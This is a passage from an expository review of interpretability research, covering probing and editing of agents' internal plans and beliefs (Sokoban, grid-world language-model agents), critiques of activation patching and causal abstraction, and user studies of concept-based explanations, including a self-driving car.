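The researchers concluded that the agents learn to model one another's intentions. But they never overwrote the decoded goals to see whether the agent moved differently, so the result shows only that the information was present. Some of that information may have been about the agent's own destination. If all three agents end up at different landmarks, knowing one agent's destination leaves two possibilities for each of the others, so a probe could be right half the time even if the agent represented only its own destination.

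Agents can also coordinate without using such information. Under the standard training method, each agent came to favour one landmark. In one run, agent 3 ended up at landmark 3 in 99% of the episodes in which the team covered all three landmarks. Matiisen and colleagues then paired it with two scripted partners that each went straight to a fixed landmark. The team succeeded 78% of the time when the partners left landmark 3 free, but 5% and 2% of the time when they left one of the other two free. The decoding results came from a second set of agents, whose order was shuffled in every training episode. These agents did about equally well with familiar and scripted partners. They may well have used the information the probe found, but nobody tested whether they did.

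A probe can detect a property that the network doesn't use, because the probe has its own weights. It computes one weighted sum of the hidden activity, while the network's next layer computes others, and a property that is clear in the probe's sum can cancel out in all of those. This is probably common, since hidden activity is computed from the observation and can preserve much of it, whether or not that information is needed for the decision.

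### Plans on a Sokoban board

The best evidence that an ordinary network acts on a plan comes from the Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied. Its network has three layers of memory laid out like the board, each with 32 numbers per square. It updates this memory in three steps, called ticks, before every move. Its designers gave it no model for simulating the future.

For each square, the researchers probed for the direction in which a box will next leave it and the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Probes given only the network's 32 numbers for a single square predicted both directions far better than probes given the board itself. Adding the numbers for neighbouring squares hardly improved the predictions, so the network seems to store each part of the plan at the square it concerns. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from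 boxes to targets, with an occasional arrow missing.

The routes grow from tick to tick, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and several often grow at once. In some levels, an obvious short route appears first but turns out to be impossible, and a longer one replaces it. Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the decoded plan matched the agent's later moves increasingly well. Since nothing on the board had changed, the improvement must have come from computation inside the network.

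To test whether the plan guides the agent, they changed it. A probe has a vector of 32 weights, w_k, for each possible prediction k. They added this vector to the memory g at a chosen square:

g′ = g + w_k

The researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the vector for "never" along the short route, and the vector for the direction that leads into the long route at its start. The table compares how often the agent then solved the level by the long route with how often it did so after edits that used random vectors of similar size.

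| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors often worked too, though their success rates varied greatly, so disturbing the short route can be enough to divert the agent. The 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs. But the probe vectors succeeded much more often than random ones in every layer, and the edit specified only the first step of the long route. In the published examples, the network filled in the rest, and the decoded arrows shifted to the new path before the agent followed it.

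Altering the Sokoban plan changes where the agent and the boxes go, even though the probe learned the plan as a forecast of those movements. The plan therefore works like the shopper's list in Anscombe's example, which guides what he buys. Altering the detective's list would not change the purchases, because it only records them.

### How the network builds the plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in another network with the same architecture. They found that they could read the plan without a probe. A channel is one of the 32 numbers in a layer, taken across the whole board. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 are what they call path channels. A high value at some square in the channel for "right" means that a box or the agent will move right from that square. The network fills in these channels as follows:

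1. Weights that read the picture of the board activate path channels next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. Other weights copy this activity to the next square in the same direction, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Weaker weights let a route turn a corner.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which the same copying weights pass back along the route, erasing its last few steps so that another route can emerge.
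4. Where two routes compete at a square, the channels for different directions suppress one another until the strongest is left.

Several experiments support this account. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. When the researchers removed the weights through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, two equally good routes both stayed active. Multiplying the copying weights by 1.4 let the agent, which had trained on 10×10 boards, solve a 40×40 level.

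Taufeeque and colleagues tried to force the agent to make a different next move. Editing the box-movement channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for an earlier probe's directions. For the channels that represent the agent's own movement, the success rates were 53.2% and 20.7%. The researchers explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. A probe can therefore find a plan that guides the agent's actions but represent it inaccurately.

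One finding bears on Dennett's view. Each step in Sokoban slightly reduces the agent's reward, and the agent generally takes the shorter of two routes, so "it prefers short routes" predicts its behaviour well. This preference is a real pattern in the agent's behaviour, but the path channels don't represent the length of a route. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route's chain of activity is the first to connect the target to the box. The researchers used this knowledge to get the agent to take the longer of two routes.

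Sokoban is a favourable case because the network's memory has the same layout as the board and almost everything that matters is local. Even so, 21 channels remain unlabelled. Taufeeque and colleagues analysed one network in detail and found the same main components in four others. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a different type of network playing Sokoban and in a small version of Pac-Man.

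### The belief-action gap

Language models that act as agents are harder to study this way because they have no internal board to read, and they write hundreds of words of reasoning before each move. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such an agent's moves fit its beliefs and preferences. The agent was gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, in a 9×9 text grid with walls, a key, a locked door and a goal. At every step the model sees the whole grid and whether it holds the key, reasons, and chooses left, right, up or down. The researchers analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 runs.

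They needed two estimates for each decision. Probes on the model's activity gave a probability for every possible state of the game, meaning the agent's position, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open. Call this decoded belief q. They then inferred preferences by working backwards from the model's choices. This method, inverse reinforcement learning, gives each state a value such that moves into highly valued states are the ones the model tends to choose. Write Q(s,a) for the value of the state that action a leads to from state s, and E for the average over states weighted by q. If the model chose action a, its expected regret is

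Δ = E[max Q(s,a′)] − E[Q(s,a)]

where the maximum is over all four moves a′. Regret compares the chosen move with what an agent that knew its exact state could achieve. It splits into two parts:

R = max E[Q(s,a′)] − E[Q(s,a)]

I = E[max Q(s,a′)] − max E[Q(s,a′)]

so that Δ = R + I. The first part, R, is the belief-action gap, which is what the agent loses by not choosing the best single move given its belief. The second part, I, is the value of information, which is how much more it could gain by learning its true state before moving.

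In an example that Okcu and colleagues constructed, the agent is unsure which of nine positions it occupies and moves right. That move has an expected value of 2.47, while moving up has 3.95, the highest of any single move under this belief. If the agent could learn its position first, it could expect 5.34. The regret is therefore 2.87, of which about half (R = 1.48) comes from acting against the belief and the rest (I = 1.39) from the belief's uncertainty.

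To see what reasoning changes, they compared the model's normal moves with moves they forced it to make before any reasoning.

| Average over all 3,194 decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret, Δ | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap, R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of information, I | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

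After reasoning, the agent's moves fitted the decoded beliefs better, but the beliefs were less precise. On states not seen in training, the probes found the agent's exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. Their accuracy on whether it held the key fell from 100% to 89.5%. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making the agent's beliefs about its surroundings more precise.

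The fall in R is hard to interpret, though. The researchers fitted the values separately to the moves the model made before and after reasoning. On new states, the fitted values predicted 29.2% of the moves before reasoning, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four moves, and 45.2% after. Values that describe the agent's choices better also make those choices look more sensible, so R could fall even if the agent relied on its beliefs no more than before. The blurrier beliefs may also contribute, because averaging over more positions tends to bring the expected values of the four moves closer together. R fell in every subset of decisions the researchers examined, but that does not rule out either effect.

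The blurring also doesn't show that the model lost information about its position, because the grid stays in the prompt and the model can draw on it at any point. The probes read only the activity at the last three tokens (words or pieces of words) before the answer, and by then that activity may mostly concern the decision.

More direct evidence suggests that the model sometimes fails to act on information it has. In three cases where it walked into a wall, it correctly answered in a separate run that the way was blocked. In a related grid with four rooms, the researchers fitted the same kind of value model to the best possible moves instead of the model's own. The value model's accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0%, so the model's activity contains the information needed to work out the best move. But the fitting procedure did some of that work, and the model may never have done it itself.

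### When the decision settles

Okcu and colleagues also stopped the model at many points in its reasoning and forced it to choose a move. They define commitment as the earliest of these points after which the preferred move never changes. Across 1,276 decisions, the median commitment came 49% of the way through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the text stated a clear conclusion, the preference had nearly always settled before that statement, typically 523 tokens earlier.

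We can identify the commitment point only in hindsight. Even when the model gave the eventual move a probability above 90%, its preference still had an 8.9% chance of changing again later. In much of the text after commitment, the model may still be checking its choice, even if it ends up confirming it.

Changes in the model's beliefs explained few of the changes in its preferred move. At many points the researchers asked the model six questions, four about whether the neighbouring squares were walls, one about the key and one about the door. The correctness of at least one answer changed in only 14 of the 682 cases where the preferred move changed. All six answers stayed correct in 66 of the 161 cases where the preference shifted from a best move to a worse one. However, none of the questions was about the route, so a change in the model's belief about which way around a wall leads to the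 key would not have changed its answers. Including the answers did improve predictions of whether the model was about to abandon a good move.

### Replacing the reasoning and editing the activity

Okcu and colleagues then intervened on the decision in two ways. First, they took the prompt from one decision and attached part of the reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. The model gave the other decision's move an average probability of 60–67%, and the move it had originally made with that prompt 13–17%. Second, they added a single sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. The model always switched if it had given the move it originally went on to make a probability below 70%, and it still switched in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the move only 9.6% of the time.

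Editing the internal activity had much less effect. The edits targeted the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, where a probe could predict fairly well how settled the model's choice was. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Copying a small part of the activity from another decision never produced the intended move, while copying all of it for those tokens did so 20.8% of the time.

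This is a clear example of information that a probe can decode but researchers cannot use to control the action, though it is weaker evidence that the action doesn't depend on that information. The probe measured how settled the model's choice was, not which move it favoured, so there was little reason to expect edits at that location to control the choice. The comparison with text is also uneven, because transplanted reasoning changes everything the model can look back on, while an edit to 12 tokens leaves in place hundreds of earlier ones that still support the original move. Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direction already known to steer this model, so they could not check whether their edits could work at all.

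They also never edited the beliefs they had decoded, about the agent's position, the key or the door. The most direct test of whether those beliefs guide the agent's moves would be to make the model represent the door as open and see whether the agent heads for the goal.

### Strengthening a belief

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, edited representations that they call beliefs, and the models' decisions shifted. They define a belief as an internal representation that arises in response to the input and guides the response, whether or not the model takes it to be true. They asked the models questions such as what the capital of France is, sometimes adding a false claim that it is New York.

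To measure how strong a belief is, the researchers took the internal activity at one point in the reasoning and inserted it into a second run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the text that followed mentioned Paris, that point counted towards Paris. A belief's dominance is the share of points that count towards it. For Google's Gemma 3, the dominance of the true answer minus that of the false one was typically 0.45 for the plain question. It fell to −0.22 when the prompt attributed the false claim to an anonymous Reddit post, and to −0.40 when the prompt attributed it to *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

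The researchers then picked a point where the activity encoded only the answer the model had not chosen. They added this activity repeatedly during the reasoning and, at the end, measured how strongly the model favoured one answer over the other. In Gemma and Meta's Llama 3.3, the preference shifted in the expected direction in 66.7–85.4% of cases, depending on the model, the task and the answer. Random noise and unrelated representations had no similar effect. In some cases the final answer flipped even when the researchers kept the written reasoning unchanged, so the effect did not depend entirely on the text.

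The two studies counted success differently and made different kinds of edits, which may help explain why this result seems to contradict the weak edits in the grid world. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues counted any shift in the right direction, even if the answer stayed the same, so an edit with no systematic effect would succeed about half the time. Okcu and colleagues required the model to choose one particular move out of four. One study added activity throughout the reasoning, at a strength tuned in advance, while the other changed a short stretch at the end.

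The tasks also differ in how a belief leads to an action. In the question-answering task, strengthening the model's representation of "New York" makes it favour the answer "New York". The belief and the action have the same content, so the edit may have done little more than make a word more likely. In the grid, believing that the door is locked doesn't by itself favour any move. The agent has to combine that belief with a goal and a route, which is what Herrmann and Levinstein's use criterion requires of a belief. The question-answering result is good evidence that the representations influence the decision, but it doesn't show whether the models use them as an agent uses a belief to pursue a goal.

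### Edits that create the variable they seem to find

Even a successful edit can be misleading. Many researchers use patching, where they run a network on one input while copying in part of its internal activity from a run on another. If the output changes as expected, they conclude that the copied part carries the relevant information. A popular method called distributed alignment search learns which direction in the activity to copy by training that direction so that copying along it changes the output as intended.

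Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can go wrong with a network of three hidden units. It turns an input x into the hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The output always equals x and comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, and the second is connected to the output but is always zero.

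The network's hidden values are (1, 0, 1) on input 1 and (5, 0, 5) on input 5. Suppose we patch the first run from the second along the direction that weights the first two units equally. The average of those units is 0.5 in the first run and 2.5 in the second, so the patch raises both by 2. The disconnected first unit is the only one of the two that differs between the runs, but the patch also activates the dormant second unit. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output the network would give for input 5, although the patch didn't change the third unit, which normally carries the input to the output.

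Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The model had to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. For example, if Mary and John go to a store and John hands over a bottle of milk, the missing last word is "Mary". They searched one of the model's internal layers, and the running total to which all layers add their outputs, for a direction that represents which of the two names comes first. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100%, the preference is gone, and beyond that it reverses.

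| What they copied | Single layer | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| All of the activity | −8% | 123.6% |
| One learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the single layer, copying the full activation slightly helped the model give the right answer, but copying one direction cut its preference for that answer almost in half. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot influence the output. In the residual stream, the running total of the layers' outputs, the learned direction kept nearly all of its effect after the same removal. The researchers regard this direction as a faithful finding, and earlier work on how GPT-2 completes these sentences had also pointed to that location.

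### Whether such edits are illusions

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test also rejects good explanations. In the three-unit network, everyone agrees that the third unit carries the input. But that unit's direction also has a technically disconnected part, because some changes that involve the unit cancel out before the output. Without that part, patching from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so an effect that depends on a disconnected part is not necessarily an illusion.

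Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. The learned direction in the single layer changed the model's actual answer only 4.2% of the time, which they count as a failure to find anything. In another experiment, on factual knowledge, Makelov and colleagues had trained a direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues argue that researchers should train a direction on many examples, test it on new ones, and compare the network with a more detailed account of its workings than "it returns the right answer".

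Makelov and colleagues anticipated part of this. They grant that the roles of the units in the toy network depend on how one chooses to describe its hidden values. They also address the low rate of changed answers, pointing out that several components often contribute to the same decision, so a component that consistently removes half of the preference matters even if it cannot change the answer alone.

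More recently, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explained when a part of the activity can have a larger effect than the whole. If one splits the activity into perpendicular parts, then to a first approximation

effect of the whole = effect of the part + effect of the rest

Part of a layer can have a larger effect than the whole layer only if the rest has an opposing effect. In GPT-2's single layer, the rest would have to contribute about −55%. A training method that keeps rewarding larger effects favors such parts, whether or not they represent the concept more cleanly. In one small language model that classified film reviews, editing a learned direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the method to match the effect of replacing the entire input, most of the excess disappeared. They conclude that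 a larger effect from a learned edit is not in itself stronger evidence.

### Fitting any account to any network

Patching results often support the larger claim that a network carries out a certain algorithm. Researchers make this claim precise with causal abstraction. They look for a map from the network's activity to the algorithm's variables, such that changing a variable in the algorithm leads to the same output as changing the corresponding activity in the network. For an agent, the algorithm might be "form a belief about the door, then decide whether to fetch the key".

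Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be mapped perfectly to any algorithm that gives the same outputs, if there are no limits on the map. The assumptions are roughly that the network's activity preserves the differences between inputs, and that changing the activity can produce every output. A flexible enough map can then do the reasoning that the researcher credits to the network, by calculating the algorithm's variables from the activity and translating each changed variable back into activity that gives the required output.

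Sutter and colleagues fitted flexible maps between language models with random weights and an algorithm for completing sentences with names. The match was perfect, even though the models had learned nothing. They also fitted the algorithm to small trained models that cannot do the task.

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, which are too simple to do much reasoning. Sutter and colleagues agree that their result doesn't apply to these. But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and growing evidence suggests they don't always. It also doesn't prevent the problem in the three-unit network, where every step is linear. Sutter and colleagues also found that the map needed for a perfect match becomes simpler as a language model trains. This suggests that comparing the trained network with an untrained copy would be a more useful check. If a simple map fits only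 the trained network, some of the structure must come from what the network learned.

The Sokoban plans hold up well against these objections. Bush and colleagues trained their probes to predict the agent's moves rather than searching for edits with large effects, and the resulting vectors worked much better than random ones. Taufeeque and colleagues don't need a learned map, because they read the plan from single channels and trace through the weights how the network builds it.

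Two different accounts of a network can also both be true. Wu and colleagues note that a network computing x − x + x copies its input in two ways, and that neither description is wrong. Similarly, "the agent plans to push this box right" and "the channel for right is active at this square" describe the same plan at different levels of detail. They conflict only where they predict different results, as the accounts based on the probe and the channels did when researchers tried to redirect the agent's own movement.

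## Whether concept explanations help people predict an agent and correct it

Most people who rely on an agent will never trace its weights or overwrite its internal variables. They need an explanation that helps them predict what the agent will do in a new case, notice when it is wrong and correct it effectively. Researchers can measure all three by comparing people who saw the explanation with people who did not.

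People can like or trust an explanation that doesn't help them predict the agent. Rountree and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose "passenger pickup" concept activates without affecting what the car does. Suppose the car stops beside a pickup zone because parked vehicles are too close. A passenger who reads "passenger pickup" sees a sensible reason for the stop and may trust the car more. But that passenger will wrongly expect the car to stop at an empty pickup zone, and will be surprised when it stops beside parked vehicles elsewhere.

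Agreeing with a model is also poor evidence of understanding it. If a model is right 80% of the time, someone who always accepts its answer is right 80% of the time and never catches a mistake.

### Sorting emails and sparrows

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far. In it, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and 342 people tried to tell two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items without feedback, and the model got eight of the ten right. The model used a weighted sum of six concepts, such as "time pressure" for the emails and "striped chest" for the birds. The table shows how often people gave the right answer with each of four kinds of support.

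| What people saw | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and the concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

On the bird task, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than unaided people. But seeing concepts gave no significant overall advantage over seeing only the model's answer on either task, and people would have scored 80% by copying the model every time.

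Concepts helped people notice some errors. On emails that the model misjudged, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer. The groups did not differ significantly on birds that the model misjudged.

People who could change the concept values mostly changed values that were wrong. On the birds, they changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the correct ones. They identified 88% of the birds correctly when they had changed something and 79% when they had not. On the emails, changing concept values made no difference to accuracy, perhaps because there was little to gain. The email model was right on 92.3% of its test set with its own concept values and on about 93% with the true ones.

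About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises the group's accuracy on birds to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the answer. People who chose to use the feature may have been more careful, although Bogani and colleagues point out that the same exclusion made no difference on the emails. Those who used it also trusted the model slightly less, rating it lower than the answer-only group did on whether it could outperform a novice.

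Participants in the study were not asked to predict the model's answer, because everyone who received support saw it. Sometimes they could not have predicted it from the display, which showed each concept as a blue or grey box, while the model used graded values. The instructions included a warning that the same boxes could accompany different answers.

### Corrections by clinicians and card players

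In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) found clearer signs of misplaced trust. They gave 12 dermatology clinicians a model that judged whether skin conditions were malignant, and 104 other people a model that advised them on blackjack.

Blackjack players who saw concepts chose the best move more often than players who saw only the advice (91.0% against 84.6% with the more accurate of two models). Across both models, players agreed with the advice more often when they had changed a concept than when they had not (86.7% against 77.1%), but their moves were not significantly better. Among players who had the more accurate model and could change its concepts, those who did so agreed with it more often than those who did not (92.9% against 78.8%) but chose the best move slightly less often (83.8% against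 86.6%). These groups were tiny, so the difference in moves could easily be due to chance.

The clinicians agreed with the model's first answer on 65.6% of the images where they changed a concept and 81.8% of the others. The model was right on 70% of the images. Furby and colleagues conclude that changing concepts helped the clinicians adjust their trust to the model's accuracy. But clinicians would also be more likely to change a concept when they already doubted the answer, which would produce the same pattern.

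Only 14 of the clinicians' 93 changes altered the model's answer. Across both studies, people's corrections often made the concept values more accurate but mostly did not improve the model's answers. Corrections helped the tag robots far more, but those came from an algorithm that supplied every true value at every step. People typically changed two or three values, sometimes just to see what would happen.

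### What a driver believed about a self-driving car

The best-known test with an agent took place in a real car. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) started with a planner trained on 80 hours of expert driving. The planner proposes several paths, scores each for how closely it resembles human driving, and picks the path with the highest score. The researchers replaced the last scoring layer with a concept classifier and a new scoring layer that receives only the concept values. In simulation, this changed the measures of driving performance by less than 1%.

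A dashboard showed the concepts as percentages while an experienced safety driver tested the car on closed roads. In three situations, the display changed what the driver believed or did.

| What the car did | What the driver first believed | What the display showed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped before a pickup zone | The zone made it stop | "Close to another vehicle" was high | The driver moved it away from parked cars, and it set off |
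| Stopped beside a traffic cone | The cone made it stop | "Approaching stopped vehicle" peaked just before the stop | The team removed the cone, and it stopped in the same place |
| Stopped for a cyclist | It was responding to the cyclist | "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1% | The driver began engaging self-driving at lower speeds |

The driver was right to be cautious around the cyclist. The car's sensors had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and chose paths that would have hit them. A separate rule-based safety system had stopped the car each time.

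Kenny and colleagues then showed 120 people an online reconstruction of these events. One group saw the concept explanations and the other saw a generic explanation. Participants rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief. Agreement averaged 3.37 with the concept explanations and 5.46 with the generic one, a very large difference.

This shows that people gave up a wrong belief, but not that they could predict what the car would do. A later version of the study, published in Nature in September 2026, comes closer to testing what matters to users. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the explanations significantly improved people's predictions of the car's behaviour in online studies that used situations recorded on Las Vegas roads.

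It is less clear whether the displayed concepts caused the car's actions. Tomov (2026), writing for the car's developer, Motional, says in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that if the car brakes, "it's because a given concept triggered it". In the cyclist tests, however, the safety system braked the car. In the pickup-zone test, the researchers used a variant in which the concept display ran alongside the planner and did not affect the driving, yet the driver's new prediction was still correct.

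Removing the cone ruled out the old explanation but didn't establish the new one. The concept labels describe the scene, which is the same for every path the planner evaluates, but the scoring layer can rank one path above another only if their concept values differ. So the values must also carry information about the path, which is a form of leakage. "Approaching stopped vehicle" might have peaked partly because the planner was already favouring a path that stopped. The concept predictions were also often wrong. On new data, the classifier detected 77% of the concepts present, but only 23% of its detections were correct.

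### How many concepts people can use

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how people cope with longer lists of concepts. They divided 125 people into four groups and showed them photographs of places such as bedrooms. Three groups marked which concepts were present, each working from a list of 8, 16 or 32. A program used weights fitted to an image classifier's behaviour to turn these marks into a score for each of four possible answers. The highest-scoring answer counted as the person's prediction of the classifier's answer. The fourth group had no concept list and predicted the classifier's answer from ten example images per answer.

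| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Correct predictions | Typical time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so both kinds of explanation helped, but the concepts had little or no advantage over the examples. The researchers included only photographs for which the true concepts gave the right prediction, and a program did all the arithmetic, so the errors in the concept groups came from people misjudging which concepts were present.

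Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts, while most current models that identify birds use 112. The recommended limit is based more on people's effort and preferences than on how well they predicted the model's output, which hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts. When people were offered a choice of 4 to 64 concepts, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. If an agent acts every second, even eight concepts would be too many for a person to check before each action.

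Some designers now have their models use only a few concepts for each case. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, warn that a short list can still be wrong. Suppose a photograph shows seven of 112 possible attributes, and a model lists five, only one of which is present. The model is right about 102 of the 112 attributes, or 91%, because it correctly leaves out most of the absent ones, but four of the five reasons a user reads are false. Their proposed measure therefore combines the shortness of the list, the share of listed concepts that are present, and the accuracy of the final answer. In their study with people, this measure matched users' trust better than standard measures did, but that doesn't show that it matches users' ability to predict the model.

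Because studies with people are slow and expensive, some researchers instead ask a language model to read the explanations and predict the classifier's outputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) finds that language models can make these predictions without using the explanations. For example, a model might judge for itself that a film review is positive and guess that the classifier did too. Its success would then be weak evidence that the explanations would help a person.

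### When a good prediction is not enough

If a concept explanation improves people's predictions over many varied cases, Dennett would count that as evidence that it explains the agent's behaviour. But better predictions don't show that the concept produced the action. In the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, the classifier never received the concepts that people used to predict its answers. The researchers fitted the explanations afterwards by finding which concepts went with which answers.

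Suppose an agent acts on a hidden cause Z, while its user predicts it from a displayed concept C. The user succeeds whenever the two point to the same action:

accuracy of the user's predictions = share of cases in which C and Z point to the same action

If that share is 98% on the roads where the user learned how the car behaves, the explanation will seem excellent. The share might be 60% in another city, and the user couldn't tell this from experience. Someone who predicted the Pong agent's moves from the ball would have had the same problem, because their predictions would have been good until the enemy's paddle stopped following the ball.

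The difference may never affect a passenger who takes the same route every day, but it matters a great deal to someone deciding whether the car can drive in a new place or without one of its safety systems. The statement "It stops for cyclists" was correct in every test by Kenny and colleagues, but it would have been dangerously wrong with the rule-based system switched off.

It also matters when people try to correct the agent. In the pickup-zone test, moving the car away from the parked vehicles got it going again. Overwriting "close to another vehicle" on the display would have done nothing, because the planner did not use that value. In the cyclist case, an engineer had to find out that the planner lacked the right input before anyone could fix the problem. A driver who had only learned to predict the stops would not have known there was a problem to fix.

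## Tests that separate an explanation from a label

Suppose an agent has to get into a room. The door is locked half the time, and a key is near half the time, whether or not the door is locked. If the door is unlocked, the best action is to go through it. If it is locked, the best action is to fetch the key if the key is near, and otherwise to take the long way round.

Four different agents face this task many times. Each displays the concept "the door is locked", and the display is always right.

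- Agent A acts on that belief alone. It fetches the key whenever the door is locked, however far away the key is.
- Agent B computes its action from a residual that holds the state of the door and the distance of the key. Its action rule gives the displayed belief no weight.
- Agent C has no residual, but its confidence encodes the key's distance. It outputs 0.95 for a locked door with the key near, 0.75 for a locked door with the key far, and 0.05 for an unlocked door. Its action rule goes through the door below 0.5, fetches the key above 0.85 and takes the long way in between.
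- Agent D has a second concept, "the key is near", which is also always right, and acts on both.

A, B and D output 0.95 for every locked door and 0.05 for every unlocked one. The rules of A and D treat any output above 0.5 as locked.

| Measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of "locked" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Agent chooses the best action | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
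| Action changes when someone flips "locked" | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Information about the key in the "locked" variable | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0.5 bits | 0 bits |
| Agent chooses the best action after rounding to yes or no | 75% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| A reader of the yes-or-no concepts predicts the action | 100% | 75% | 75% | 100% |

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. When the door is locked, C's number reveals where the key is, which is one bit. When the door is unlocked, it reveals nothing, so the average is 0.5 bits. After rounding, C receives 1 for every locked door and always fetches the key, as A does.

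The last row assumes a reader who has watched the agent long enough to know its habits. For B and C, that reader always predicts the action correctly when the door is unlocked but has to guess between two equally likely actions when it is locked, so the reader's accuracy is ½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%.

No single row of the table distinguishes all four agents. Flipping the belief singles out B, and measuring leakage singles out C. Rounding groups A with C and B with D, while the reader's predictions group A with D and B with C. The last two rows are the only pair that distinguishes all four.

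The displayed concepts fully explain what A and D do, although A is the worst of the four at the task. They explain part of C's decision. "The door was locked" explains why C did not walk through, but not why it fetched the key instead of going around. The same sentence describes the door correctly for B but does not explain B's choice, because B's belief that the door was locked did not affect it.

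### What the four tests can miss

We can learn more from flipping the belief if we vary the number we insert and record which action follows. At an unlocked door, we could overwrite the belief with 0.95 and then with 0.75. A fetches the key both times, and B walks through the door both times. C fetches the key at 0.95 and takes the long way at 0.75, wherever the key is. D fetches the key if it is near and takes the long way if it is far, with either number. This test distinguishes all four, but only an experimenter who already suspected that the exact number mattered would think of trying both values.

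Changing the real door instead of the belief would make B look just like D. If we lock the real door in front of B, its action and the display both change every time.

Researchers working with images usually intervene by supplying the true concept values. Espinosa Zarlenga treats improvement under such corrections as a practical test of whether a model uses its concepts correctly. Here every belief is already right, so corrections cannot improve anything. If "true" means exactly 1 or 0, corrections have the same effect as rounding, so C gets worse and B still passes unchanged. Someone has to insert a false belief to expose B.

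A flip can also wrongly suggest that a concept plays no role. Suppose a fifth agent treats the door as locked if either its concept or a copy in its residual indicates "locked". Changing the concept from "locked" to "unlocked" has no effect, because the copy still indicates "locked", while changing it from "unlocked" to "locked" changes the action. An experimenter who tried only the first direction would find that 0% of flips changed the action. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this as a common problem in large networks, where several pathways may each be enough to produce the same behaviour and the others compensate when a researcher removes one.

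Some evidence suggests that rounding affects real models much as it affects these agents. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) reports that rounding substantially reduced an ordinary concept model's accuracy on birds, as it does for C. It barely changed the accuracy of hybrid models that can also use information outside their concepts, as B does. The concepts were about as accurate as before.

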